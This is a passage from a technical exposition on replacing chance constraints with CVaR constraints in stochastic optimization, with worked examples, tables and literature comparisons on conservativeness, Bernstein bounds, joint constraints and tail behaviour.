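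They compared three convex safe sets: the CVaR set, a square and a disc. The square comes from requiring the limit to hold for every (ξ₁, ξ₂) inside a disc of probability 1 − ε. The third set, a disc in the space of decisions, comes from splitting the limit into two parts and allotting ε/2 to each part. At ε = 0.5 the other two sets both contain the CVaR set. At ε = 0.05 none of the three contains another, as one can see by calculating how far each extends along an axis (y = 0) and along the diagonal (y = x).

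| Largest x allowed | ε = 0.5, axis | ε = 0.5, diagonal | ε = 0.05, axis | ε = 0.05, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Square | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Disc | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| CVaR | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Other safe convex constraints can give a better optimum than CVaR because the CVaR bound depends on the size of each scenario's margin, whereas the chance constraint depends only on its sign. The 2026 scaling paper uses this difference. Multiplying one scenario's margin by a positive number does not change the chance constraint but gives a different CVaR constraint, which is also convex and safe. In the paper's example, two scenarios are equally likely, ε = 2/3, and the objective is to minimise 2x₁ + x₂ with both variables non-negative. The first scenario requires x₁ ≥ 1 and the second x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Only one requirement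 has to hold, so the best decision is (0, 1), where the objective is 1. Under the CVaR constraint the minimum is 2. Multiplying the second scenario's margin by α > 3 lowers the minimum to 1 + 3/α, or 1.1 at α = 30.

Rescaling also shows what the ordinary CVaR constraint leaves undecided. In the three-scenario example, raising ε to 0.4 still allows only one failure, so the chance constraint doesn't change. CVaR now puts weight 5/6 on the worst margin and 1/6 on the second worst, and its feasible set is still empty. But multiply the margins of the first and third scenarios by 10, and at x = 0 the margins are −10, 2 and −10, which gives a CVaR of exactly zero. Larger multipliers bring in more of the left ray. Multiplying the second and third margins instead brings in the right ray. Choosing the multipliers thus amounts to choosing which scenario to let fail, the same combinatorial choice that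 made the chance constraint hard in the first place, and finding the best multipliers is NP-hard. (At ε = 1/3 exactly, no multipliers help, because CVaR is the largest margin and rescaling can't change its sign.)

In *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022) prove a result about all convex subsets in a related setting, where the chance constraint must hold for every distribution close to the observed data. They write the feasible set with extra variables and one slope between 0 and 1 for each data point. A slope of 0 counts the constraint as violated at that point. Each choice of slopes gives a convex set, and every convex subset of the feasible set lies inside one of these sets. The best choice recovers the exact optimum, but finding it is NP-hard. CVaR corresponds to setting every slope to 1, which is best only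 if all the slopes have to be equal.

Papers often omit this qualification. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) calls the CVaR set "the tightest convex inner approximation" and treats this as well known. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase, with "conservative" in place of "inner". Ovalle and colleagues present the generating-function construction, but then call CVaR the least conservative convex approximation without restricting the claim to that construction. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) makes the weaker but correct claim that CVaR gives "a convex conservative approximation". In practice, someone who believes the unrestricted claim and finds the CVaR solution's objective value too high will wrongly conclude that only nonconvex methods can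 improve on it.

### The Bernstein approximation

The best bound in the family can be hard to compute. Suppose the margin is a sum,

$$g(x,\xi)=g_0(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\xi_j\,g_j(x),$$

with independent random variables ξ_j whose distributions are simple and known. Whether the hinge is positive depends on the whole sum, so its expectation is in general an integral over d dimensions. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that no efficient way to compute it is apparent even in this case.

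The exponential $\psi(z)=e^z$ avoids the problem, because the exponential of a sum is a product, and the expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations. Let $\Lambda_j(u)=\log E[e^{u\xi_j}]$, which takes only a one-dimensional integral. Taking logarithms of $E[e^{g/s}]\le\varepsilon$ and multiplying by s gives

$$\inf_{s>0}\Big\{ g_0(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{d}s\,\Lambda_j\!\big(g_j(x)/s\big)+s\log(1/\varepsilon)\Big\}\le 0 .$$

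This is the Bernstein approximation, named after S. N. Bernstein, who used the same technique to bound the probability that a sum of independent variables is far from its mean. János Pintér had already proposed it for chance constraints, but with the scale fixed in advance. Nemirovski and Shapiro make the scale a variable, and the problem remains convex. The size of the problem doesn't depend on ε, so the method stays practical at risk levels where sampling would need millions of scenarios.

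In exchange, the exponential bound is looser. A violation of five times the scale counts as 6 under the hinge and about 148 under the exponential. If the margin is normal, the Bernstein condition requires its mean to be at least $\sqrt{2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ standard deviations below zero. At ε = 0.05 that is 2.45, compared with 2.06 for CVaR and 1.645 for the chance constraint. In the twenty-loss example with the limit at 17, the exponential bound is above 24% at every scale, however small the fifteen unspecified losses are, so at ε = 0.2 the decision fails the Bernstein condition but satisfies the CVaR constraint.

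The Bernstein approximation also needs stronger assumptions. The ξ_j must be independent, the margin must be affine in them, and each function g_j must be affine in x, or at least convex if ξ_j is never negative. The expectations $E[e^{u\xi_j}]$ must be finite, which excludes heavy tails, whereas CVaR needs only a finite mean. In their own test with 64 risky assets and cash, Nemirovski and Shapiro built the returns from lognormal variables, for which the expectation is infinite for every positive u. They therefore rounded each variable down to a discrete one with about 138 values on average. Rounding returns down can only make a portfolio look worse, so the result was still safe.

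The aim in that test was to maximise the profit that a portfolio reaches with probability at least 95%. The Bernstein portfolio had a guaranteed profit of 5.86% and fell short in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, although the constraint allowed 5%. An upper bound on the guaranteed profit of any portfolio was 7.99%. Using ε = 0.3 in the formula instead of 0.05 raised the guaranteed profit to 6.89%, and a simulation check found a shortfall in 4.3% of runs. A portfolio that had to meet its target in all of 14,684 sampled scenarios had a guaranteed profit of 5.57%.

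### Several limits at once

A joint chance constraint on m limits with margins g₁, …, g_m is a chance constraint on the largest margin g, so a CVaR constraint on g guarantees that the joint constraint holds. The CVaR constraint is convex if every g_i is, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. In the linear program, each scenario's auxiliary variable must be at least $g_i(x,\xi_k)-t$ for every i.

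The limits may be in different units, however, and then the largest margin has no natural meaning. Suppose there are ten equally likely scenarios and ε = 0.2, so that CVaR averages the worst two. A decision exceeds limit A by 3 in one scenario and stays 10 below it in the other nine. It stays 1 metre below limit B in all ten. The violation probability is 10%, so the chance constraint holds. With B in metres, the largest margin is 3 in the bad scenario and −1 in the others, so CVaR is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and the decision fails the CVaR constraint. With B in decimetres, its margin becomes −10. The largest margin is then 3 in the bad scenario and −10 in the others, so CVaR is (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5 and the same decision passes.

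One can turn this defect into a tool by choosing positive weights w_i and requiring

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\Big(\max_i\, w_i\,g_i(x,\xi)\Big)\le 0 .$$

Every choice of weights is safe, but the right weights depend on the decision. Nemirovski and Shapiro included such scale parameters in their construction, and they note that with several limits there is no best generating function. If the roles of A and B in the example are swapped, so that the decision breaks B by 3 once and stays 1 below A throughout, the weight of 10 on B that made the first decision satisfy the CVaR constraint raises CVaR from 1 to 14.5.

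Optimising the weights together with the decision x loses convexity, because the product wz of a weight w and a margin z is not jointly convex. It equals 3 at (1, 3) and (3, 1), but 4 at their midpoint, (2, 2). Chen, Sim, Sun and Teo therefore alternate between the weights and x in *From CVaR to Uncertainty Set* (2010). Sun (2008) explains in *CVaR, Uncertainty Set, and the Joint Safeguarding Constraint* that finding the best x with the weights fixed is a convex problem of a standard type, as is improving the weights with x fixed. Alternating doesn't guarantee the best pair, but it can improve on a solution found by another method.

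Their method doesn't compute CVaR of the maximum directly, since that would again take a high-dimensional integral. It relies on the inequality

$$E\Big[\big(\max_i X_i-\beta\big)_+\Big]\le E\big[(Y-\beta)_+\big]+\sum_i E\big[(X_i-Y)_+\big],$$

which holds for any random variable Y. To see why, note that the excess of the maximum over β is at most the excess of Y over β plus the excess of the maximum over Y, and the latter is at most the sum of the separate excesses. Each term on the right involves a single quantity, for which good bounds exist, and the inequality holds however strongly the limits are correlated.

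### Splitting the risk budget

The older approach divides ε among the limits. If limit i fails with probability at most ε_i and the ε_i add up to at most ε, then by Bonferroni's inequality the probability that at least one limit fails is at most ε. Each limit then gets its own CVaR constraint at level ε_i.

The method is most conservative when the limits tend to fail together. In the extreme case of ten identical limits with normal margins and ε = 0.05, an equal split gives each limit 0.005, and each CVaR constraint requires the mean margin to be 2.89 standard deviations below zero. Constraining the CVaR of the largest margin requires only 2.06, because the maximum of ten identical margins equals each of them. Sun calls the split "often too conservative" and notes the lack of guidance on choosing the shares. Nemirovski and Shapiro observe that treating the shares as decision variables makes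 the problem nonconvex. They suggest ε/m for each limit as the simplest choice, and *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* still uses equal shares.

An equal split can rule out a decision that an unequal split allows. In the example with limits A and B, a share of 0.1 for A puts only the bad scenario in its tail, so its CVaR is 3. With a share of 0.15, the tail also includes half of a scenario with margin −10, and the CVaR is negative. Limit B needs almost no share, since its margin is −1 in every scenario. The decision is therefore feasible under an unequal split, but not under the unweighted maximum with B in metres.

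With the right weights, however, the maximum is never worse than a split into CVaR constraints. Suppose each separate constraint holds at a positive scale, so that $E[(g_i+s_i)_+]\le\varepsilon_i s_i$. Set w_i = 1/s_i. Dividing by s_i gives $E[(w_ig_i+1)_+]\le\varepsilon_i$, and therefore

$$E\Big[\big(\max_i w_i g_i+1\big)_+\Big]\le\sum_i E\big[(w_ig_i+1)_+\big]\le\sum_i\varepsilon_i\le\varepsilon .$$

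This is the CVaR constraint on the weighted maximum, at scale 1. We can also use the proof to choose starting weights, by solving the split problem first and taking the reciprocals of its scales. In the 2008 talk, Sun described a test of the alternating method on a network of 15 locations with uncertain demand, where each location could also draw on its neighbours' stock. The method started from an equal split and ran for twenty rounds. The working-paper version of *From CVaR to Uncertainty Set* reports an improvement of 8–12% over the standard approach on a network problem of this kind.

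Splitting is still useful when the separate chance constraints are already tractable. With two linear limits, normally distributed coefficients and ε = 0.05, an equal split using the exact formula requires the mean margin of each limit to be at least 1.96 standard deviations below zero. The CVaR constraint on the maximum requires at least 2.06 for each limit, whatever the weights. The split is therefore less strict, but it would not be if it used CVaR for each limit. For chance constraints that must hold for all distributions near the data, Chen and colleagues show that neither CVaR nor Bonferroni is better in general and that either can be arbitrarily far from the optimum. They also cite a 2013 result by Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem that the CVaR approximation with the best weights is exact when only the mean and covariance are known.

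### When convexity fails

CVaR gives a tractable convex problem under the following conditions.

- The margin is convex in x in every scenario. If there is no randomness at all, CVaR is the margin itself, so it can't repair a margin that was nonconvex to begin with.
- The objective is convex, and the decisions range over a convex set. Whole-number decisions violate this.
- The level ε, any weights and the probabilities of the scenarios are fixed. If the decision affects the probabilities, as when a price shifts the distribution of demand, the expectation is no longer a fixed average of convex functions.
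- The expected violation is finite. Otherwise CVaR is infinite and every decision fails, even one that breaks the limit very rarely.
- Someone can compute the expectation, or approximate it with scenarios. Lubin and colleagues know of no standard problem class that covers the CVaR version of their power-line constraint, and evaluating it takes multidimensional integration.

The safety proof uses none of the convexity conditions. It applies to each decision separately and requires only a scale at which the inequality holds. If a solver stops at a poor local optimum of a nonconvex problem, the decision it returns is therefore still safe, provided that the decision's CVaR is at most zero under the true distribution. Without convexity, however, that decision isn't guaranteed to be the best one that satisfies the CVaR constraint, and the solver may fail to find a feasible decision even when one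 exists.

Even when every condition holds, the substitution can be a mistake, because the chance constraint may already be convex and easy to handle. The classic case is a single linear inequality with normal coefficients. Lubin and colleagues prove that the two-sided version, $P(a\le x^\top\xi\le b)\ge 1-\varepsilon$, is convex in $a$, $b$ and $x$ together for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2. This version applies to a power line whose flow must stay within its capacity in both directions. They also give an approximation that standard solvers handle efficiently and that allows a violation probability of at most $1.25\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.04$ in the approximation therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.05.

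## How much stricter the CVaR constraint is

How well a CVaR constraint replaces a chance constraint depends on how much stricter it is, which can be measured in two ways. The unused risk budget is the gap between ε and the violation probability of the CVaR solution. The objective loss is how much worse the best objective value is under the CVaR constraint than under the chance constraint. The unused budget is easier to find because it requires only the CVaR solution, while the objective loss also requires solving the chance-constrained problem, which is hard. But the objective loss is what the decision maker gives up, and the two measures can be very different.

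In an epidemic model from Ovalle and colleagues, a planner chooses isolation measures over time to minimize total isolation. The infected share of the population should stay at or below 2% but may exceed it for a share ε of the period, so time takes the place of probability. Under the CVaR constraint, the infected share never exceeded 2% for any ε they tried. The allowed time above 2% always went unused, yet the extra isolation required, compared with the chance constraint, ranged from almost nothing to 174%.

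| ε | Total isolation, exact constraint | Total isolation, CVaR | Cost premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10.51 | 28.81 | 174% |
| 0.10 | 18.35 | 28.81 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 26.75 | 28.81 | 7.7% |
| 0.01 | 28.74 | 28.81 | 0.2% |

With no limit at all, infections would exceed 2% for about 19% of the period. At ε = 0.15 the exact constraint therefore asks for only a little control, and enforcing the limit at every moment is a great waste. At ε = 0.01 the exact constraint is almost as demanding as a limit that always holds, so there is little to lose. (The problem is nonconvex and these are local optima. The CVaR version took about a tenth of a second to solve, and the exact version between three minutes and six hours.)

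A smaller ε does not always narrow the gap between the CVaR and exact solutions much, however. In another of their tests, heaters must bring a metal plate close to a target temperature, and up to a share ε of its area may overheat. The CVaR solution again let none of the area overheat. Its temperature error was 14% worse than the exact solution's at ε = 0.1 and 12% worse at ε = 0.001.

### The violation probability at the CVaR limit

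If a decision meets the CVaR constraint with equality, the limit on its loss L is CVaR_ε(L). The violation probability is then the probability that L exceeds the average of its tail. For several common distributions, this can be calculated in a line or two.

If L is uniform, the worst ε of outcomes are spread evenly over an interval, so their average is its midpoint. When the CVaR constraint is tight, that midpoint equals the limit, so half of the tail exceeds the limit and the violation probability is ε/2.

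If L is exponential with mean 1, its excess over any threshold is also exponential with mean 1, so CVaR is VaR + 1. L exceeds VaR with probability ε, and the excess is greater than 1 with probability 1/e, so the violation probability is ε/e, or about 0.37ε.

A Pareto loss has $P(L>z)=z^{-\gamma}$ for z ≥ 1. Given that L exceeds VaR, the ratio L/VaR has the same Pareto distribution that L started with, and for γ > 1 its mean is γ/(γ−1). CVaR is therefore γ/(γ−1) times VaR, and

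$$P(L>\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon)=\Big(\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma}\Big)^{\gamma}\varepsilon .$$

At γ = 2 this is ε/4.

For a normal loss at ε = 0.05, CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and about 2% of outcomes exceed it. The table also includes a Weibull loss with shape 1/2, which is the square of an exponential variable.

| Loss | Violation probability at ε = 0.05 | CVaR/VaR, ε = 0.05 | CVaR/VaR, ε = 0.01 | CVaR/VaR, ε = 0.001 |
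|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 2.50% | 1.03 | 1.005 | 1.0005 |
| Normal, mean 0 | 1.96% | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Exponential | 1.84% | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Weibull, shape 1/2 | 1.63% | 1.89 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Pareto, γ = 3 | 1.48% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pareto, γ = 2 | 1.25% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pareto, γ = 1.1 | 0.36% | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The exponential's violation probability, ε/e, separates two groups of distributions in the violation column. Let S(z) be the probability that L exceeds z, given that it exceeds VaR. If the loss is continuous in the tail, S(L) is uniform between 0 and 1 given that L exceeds VaR, so log S(L) has mean −1. If log S is concave, as it is for the uniform and the normal, then log S at the tail average is at least −1 by Jensen's inequality, and the violation probability is at least ε/e. If log S is convex, as it is for the Weibull with shape 1/2 and the Pareto,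 the inequality reverses and the violation probability is at most ε/e.

The ratio CVaR/VaR is easiest to convert into money when a supplier must choose a capacity x to cover a random demand L, at a cost proportional to x. The chance constraint then requires x = VaR and the CVaR constraint requires x = CVaR, so a ratio of 1.25 means that the CVaR constraint costs 25% more. Adding a constant to L changes this ratio but not the violation probability. For example, a normal demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 requires a capacity of 116.4 under the chance constraint and 120.6 under the CVaR constraint. The larger capacity costs only 3.6% more, although the violation probability under the CVaR constraint is 1.96%, as before.

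### What the unused budget is worth

At ε = 0.001, the CVaR constraint leaves 63% of the allowed failure probability unused for an exponential demand and 75% for a Pareto demand with γ = 2. It requires 14% more capacity than the chance constraint in the exponential case and 100% more in the Pareto case. The capacity figures differ much more than the unused shares because lowering the failure probability takes much less extra capacity under the exponential distribution. Dividing the probability by e adds one unit of capacity there, however large the capacity already is. Under the Pareto distribution, it multiplies capacity by $e^{1/\gamma}$, so the increase grows with the capacity.

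Anand Deo and Karthyek Murthy calculate in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* how much more capacity an electricity distributor needs to reduce its chance of excessive demand shedding from 1/1000 to 1/2000. It needs 10% more for a single exponential demand and 26% more for a single Pareto demand with γ = 3. They also find that doubling the budget of a capacity problem with heavy tails divides the failure probability by about $2^\gamma$, while doubling it with exponential demand reduces the failure probability from ε to about ε².

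### No general bound

All the distributions in the table have smooth tails. Without such an assumption, neither measure has a useful bound. Suppose the margin is −1 with probability 1 − p and M > 0 with probability p, where p ≤ ε. The chance constraint holds however large M is. The worst ε of outcomes consists of probability p at M and probability ε − p at −1, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(g)=\frac{pM-(\varepsilon-p)}{\varepsilon},$$

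and the CVaR constraint holds only if M ≤ (ε − p)/p. At ε = 0.05, a violation with probability 1% may be at most 4 times the usual slack, and one with probability 0.1% may be at most 49 times the slack. If p = ε, no violation is small enough. The same inequality limits p to ε/(M + 1), so a decision whose violations are 99 times its slack can use at most a hundredth of the budget.

The extra capacity that the CVaR constraint requires can also be arbitrarily large. Let demand be 1 on ordinary days and 101 on surge days, which have probability 1%, and let ε = 0.05. A capacity of 1 satisfies the chance constraint, while the CVaR constraint requires 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 101 = 21. Both capacities fail on every surge day and no other day, so both have a failure probability four percentage points below the limit, but the second capacity is 21 times as large. This ratio grows without limit as surge demand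 increases.

In the extreme case, demand has an infinite mean, as a Pareto demand does when γ ≤ 1. No finite capacity then meets the CVaR constraint on the shortfall, although a capacity of 20 satisfies the chance constraint when γ = 1 and ε = 0.05.

### Very small ε

Many applications set ε far below 0.05. Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart (2024), in *Optimization Under Rare Events*, cite about 10⁻⁴ for the default rate of investment-grade portfolios, 10⁻⁵ for ultra-reliable wireless networks and sometimes 10⁻⁹ for bridges and aircraft control. They, and independently Deo and Murthy, found that as ε goes to zero, the premium vanishes in relative terms if tails are light and approaches a constant factor if they are heavy.

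Blanchet and colleagues maximise a profit that is linear in non-negative decisions. Several weighted sums of non-negative risk factors must all stay below 1, and the weights are linear in the decisions, so doubling the decisions doubles each sum. As ε falls, the decisions and the profit shrink towards zero. With light tails, the ratio of the best profit under CVaR to the best profit under the chance constraint tends to 1. With power-law tails of index γ > 1, the ratio tends to 1 − 1/γ, which is two-thirds at γ = 3 and half at γ = 2.

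The proof extends the Pareto calculation to many dimensions. When a heavy-tailed loss exceeds a high threshold, the ratio of the loss to the threshold approximately follows a Pareto distribution with mean γ/(γ−1). CVaR is therefore about γ/(γ−1) times VaR for every decision, so every decision has to be multiplied by 1 − 1/γ to compensate. With light tails, the typical overshoot becomes negligible relative to the threshold as the threshold rises, so the ratio of CVaR to VaR approaches 1.

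Deo and Murthy minimise a cost and allow a wider range of constraints, which they classify by a number r. Suppose every random quantity becomes t times as large. Then r is the power for which multiplying the decision by $t^r$ makes it as safe as before. If capacity must cover demand, doubling demand calls for double the capacity, so r = 1. If a portfolio must keep its losses below a fixed amount, doubling the losses per unit calls for half the holdings, so r = −1. If x units of spending provide only √x units of capacity, r = 2. As ε goes to zero, the ratio of the best cost under CVaR to the best cost under the chance constraint tends to

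$$1\ \text{ for light tails},\qquad \Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)^{-r}\ \text{ for heavy tails.}$$

For γ = 3, the factor is 1.5 in a capacity problem, 2.25 when capacity grows with the square root of spending, and two-thirds in a portfolio problem. The portfolio objective is profit, written as a negative cost, so a factor below 1 means less profit. This result agrees with that of Blanchet and colleagues.

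The result needs the following assumptions.

- The rescaling rule that defines r holds exactly, or at least in the limit for large random quantities, and it never leads to a forbidden decision.
- Multiplying a decision by a constant multiplies its cost by the same constant, and safer rescalings cost more.
- The random quantities have a joint density. With heavy tails, it falls like a power of the distance from the origin, with the same index in every direction. With light tails, its negative logarithm grows like a power of that distance.
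- The expected margin is finite, which for linear limits and heavy tails means γ > 1.

Dependence between the random quantities affects the costs but not the limiting factor. The tail of the lognormal distribution, a common model for prices, falls between the two classes, so neither theorem covers it.

The "light" class is broad enough to include the Weibull loss with shape 1/2, whose ratio of CVaR to VaR at ε = 0.05 is 1.89, well above the 1.5 of a Pareto loss with γ = 3. The Weibull ratio tends to 1 as ε falls, but it is still 1.10 at ε = 10⁻⁹. Even for a normal loss, the ratio is 1.25 at ε = 0.05, 1.05 at 10⁻⁵ and 1.026 at 10⁻⁹. A vanishing premium in the limit is therefore weak evidence that the premium is small at 5% or 1%.

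### Premiums in numerical tests

Deo and Murthy tested their result on a supply network with five factories and 50 distribution centres, where demands are independent and the planner pays for capacity and transport. With light-tailed gamma demand (shape 2), the quantities in the CVaR solution were about 1.12 times those in the chance-constrained optimum. With Pareto demand and γ = 3, they were about 1.93 times as large, well above the limiting factor of 1.5.

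The excess over 1.5 comes from the test's Pareto distribution, which starts at zero and has $P(L>z)=(1+z/s)^{-3}$. For a single demand with this distribution, the ratio of CVaR to VaR is 1.93 at ε = 0.1 and falls slowly toward 1.5 as ε shrinks, reaching 1.64 at ε = 0.01 and 1.56 at ε = 0.001.

The contrast between 1.12 for gamma demand and 1.93 for Pareto demand probably overstates the effect of the tails. A single gamma demand has a ratio of 1.31 at ε = 0.1, and its ratio does not come close to 1.12 at any ε in the tested range of 0.05 to 0.2. A joint constraint on all 50 centres does give a ratio of about 1.12, because each centre must then fail very rarely and the ratio is lower far out in the tail. The Pareto figure matches separate constraints for each centre. With separate constraints at ε = 0.1, the ratio is 1.31 for gamma demand and 1.93 for Pareto demand.

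With both gamma and Pareto demand, the CVaR solution was close to a scaled-up copy of the optimum, as the theory predicts. Scaling it back down with a line search reduced the premium by 5 to 15 percentage points for gamma demand and 50 to 120 for Pareto demand.

*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* reports smaller losses from using CVaR on knapsack, matching and shortest-path problems with normal noise. Averaged over 20 instances of each kind, the CVaR solutions were 0.9% to 10.4% worse than the best solutions any method found. These problems have between three and ten limits each, and the CVaR method gave every limit an equal share of ε, so part of the loss comes from the split. The paper also tested a method that used the same split but replaced CVaR with the exact formula for normal noise, which helps separate the effect of the split from that of CVaR.

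| Problem | CVaR with equal split | Exact normal formula with equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Matching | 9.2% | 5.7% |
| Shortest path | 10.4% | 7.5% |

The split alone therefore accounts for 60% to 70% of the premium in these rows. On the small knapsacks, the CVaR premium fell from 5.8% at ε = 0.1 to 3.3% at ε = 0.01, consistent with the theory for light tails.

The 0.9% at the bottom of the range is misleadingly low because the sample understated the risk. It comes from the largest knapsacks at ε = 0.01, where ten limits each had a share of 0.001 and the method estimated CVaR from 1,000 scenarios, so each tail consisted of a single scenario. Only 35% of the resulting solutions satisfied the chance constraint, and the 0.9% is an average over only those.

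### The premium depends on how the margin is written

The factor γ/(γ−1) applies to margins that grow in proportion to the loss, such as demand minus capacity. A modeller can also divide each requirement by its demand, which *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* describes as a standard preprocessing step. Like the earlier scenario rescaling, this changes the CVaR constraint but not the chance constraint.

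With a single demand L, dividing the margin L − x by L gives 1 − x/L. The CVaR constraint on L − x requires the capacity x to be at least the ordinary average of the worst demands, while the constraint on 1 − x/L requires x to be at least their harmonic average, which gives large values less weight. For a Pareto demand, this lowers the required capacity from γ/(γ−1) times VaR to (γ+1)/γ times VaR. At γ = 2, the excess over VaR falls from 100% to 50%. At γ = 1, the mean is infinite and no capacity satisfies the original CVaR constraint, but twice the VaR satisfies the new one.

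Both versions are safe, so someone who only wants to limit how often failures occur should use the cheaper one. Someone who also cares about the size of shortfalls may prefer the original, because the normalised margin never exceeds 1, however large the demand.

### Whether the strictness is worth paying for

The cost premium is measured against the chance-constrained optimum, as if that were the ideal. Anyone who thinks large violations are worse than small ones can object that this is the wrong benchmark, because the extra cost brings protection that the chance constraint does not provide. Rockafellar and Uryasev similarly criticize VaR for ignoring the size of extreme losses.

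The objection has force when the available options have differently shaped tails. Suppose one investment has exponential losses and another has Pareto losses with γ = 2, each scaled so that one unit has a VaR of 1 at ε = 0.05. With a loss limit of 1, the chance constraint allows one unit of either. The CVaR constraint allows 0.75 units of the exponential investment but only 0.5 of the Pareto one, because its worst losses are much larger.

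When all the options have tails of the same shape, the CVaR constraint has the same effect as a chance constraint with a smaller ε. For a linear inequality with normal coefficients, the two constraints differ only in the multiplier on the standard deviation, so the CVaR constraint at ε = 0.05 is exactly the chance constraint at ε = 0.0196. Similarly, in Deo and Murthy's heavy-tailed limit, the CVaR solution is a rescaled chance-constrained optimum, and a chance constraint with ε multiplied by $((\gamma-1)/\gamma)^\gamma$ would lead to the same decision.

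Even where CVaR responds to the size of losses, the constraint implies a tradeoff between losses and capacity costs that nobody chose. In the surge example, raising capacity from 1 to 21 prevents no failures, but it cuts the shortfall on a surge day from 100 to 80. Since surge days have probability 1%, the 20 extra units reduce the expected shortfall by 0.2. They are worth buying only if the harm from a unit of shortfall is at least 100 times the cost of a unit of capacity. That may be true for hospital beds but not for parcel deliveries, yet the CVaR constraint requires the same capacity for both. A planner who knows the harm per unit of shortfall can put it in the objective instead.

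Some limits concern only how often a shortfall occurs. Blanchet and colleagues mention a European Union goal that power reserves should be sufficient except about once in 20 years. The size of a shortfall doesn't affect whether the operator meets such a standard, so the only benefit of using the stricter CVaR constraint is that the problem becomes convex.

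## What a CVaR limit says about the size of losses

The main argument for accepting the drawbacks of a CVaR constraint is that, unlike a chance constraint, it accounts for the size of violations, as Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018) point out in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*. According to *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020), the Basel Committee decided to replace VaR at ε = 0.01 with CVaR at ε = 0.025 for market risk, mainly because VaR does not account for losses in the tail.

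A CVaR limit bounds the average loss in the tail, but not the worst loss. It allows arbitrarily large losses if they are rare enough, and how rare they must be depends on the other losses in the tail.

### Bounds on large losses

Suppose that L is never negative and that CVaR_ε(L) ≤ c. Take any event A with probability p ≤ ε, and let t be the VaR of L, which is also non-negative. Splitting the loss into t and L − t gives

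$$E[L\,\mathbf 1_A]=tp+E[(L-t)\mathbf 1_A]\le t\varepsilon+E[(L-t)_+]=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le\varepsilon c .$$

Dividing by p shows that the mean loss in the event A is at most εc/p.

Now let A be the event that L is at least m, for some m > c. Its probability p can't exceed ε, because then VaR would be at least m, and CVaR would be above c. The mean loss in this event is at least m, so m ≤ εc/p, or

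$$P(L\ge m)\le\frac{\varepsilon c}{m}\qquad\text{for every } m>c .$$

Neither bound can be improved without further assumptions, because a loss that equals m with probability εc/m and zero otherwise attains both. With ε = 0.1 and c = 25, εc is 2.5, so the limit allows a loss of 250 with probability 1%, 2,500 with probability 0.1%, or 2.5 million with probability one in a million. In each case the worst 10% of outcomes average exactly 25.

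A limit on the ordinary mean, E[L] ≤ c, gives P(L ≥ m) ≤ c/m by Markov's inequality. A CVaR limit of c multiplies this bound by ε, but the bound still falls only in proportion to 1/m. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises limits on expected cost because extreme events can cause frequent violations even when the expected cost is within its limit. A CVaR limit has a milder version of the same weakness. For very large losses, a CVaR limit of 25 at ε = 0.1 gives no stronger guarantee than a limit of 2.5 on the mean.

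The bound is tighter if the rest of the tail is costly too. If L never falls below b, then L − b is a non-negative loss with CVaR at most c − b, and

$$P(L\ge m)\le\frac{\varepsilon(c-b)}{m-b}.$$

With b = 20 in the example, the largest possible probability of a loss of 2,500 drops from 0.1% to about 0.02%. But b can also be negative, which weakens the bound.

### When good outcomes offset bad ones

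In the constraint CVaR_ε(g) ≤ 0, the margin g is negative whenever the decision stays inside the limit. Suppose that the slack is never more than B, so that g ≥ −B. The last formula, with b = −B and c = 0, becomes

$$P(g\ge m)\le\frac{\varepsilon B}{m+B}\qquad\text{for every } m>0 .$$

At ε = 0.1, the probability of a violation of 1,000 or more is at most 0.1% if B = 10, 5% if B = 1,000 and 9.9% if B = 100,000. As B grows, the bound approaches ε, which is the bound the chance constraint gives for a violation of any size. The two-point example, with its violation of up to 4 times the slack, attains the bound. Using CVaR_ε(g) ≤ 0 to limit the size of violations therefore requires knowing how much slack the tail can contain. Slack offsets violations only within the worst ε of outcomes, so the offset matters most when violations are much rarer than ε and outcomes well inside the limit fill the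 rest of the tail.

Whether this offset is a defect depends on who benefits from the slack. *Surplus-invariant risk measures* (2017) considers it appropriate when the test is meant to weigh risk against return, but not when the test is meant to capture downside risk alone, as in solvency rules, which exist to protect a firm's creditors. A firm's surplus belongs to its owners, and creditors get back at most what they are owed. Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić (2015), in *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage*, therefore argue that the size of the surplus shouldn't affect whether a firm passes. It doesn't affect a VaR test, which depends only on the probability of default, but a bank that fails a CVaR test can pass it by increasing its surplus in the better part of the tail, even if every default stays as large and as likely as before. Koch-Medina and Munari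 (2016), in *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall*, conclude that CVaR rules don't necessarily protect creditors much better than VaR rules.

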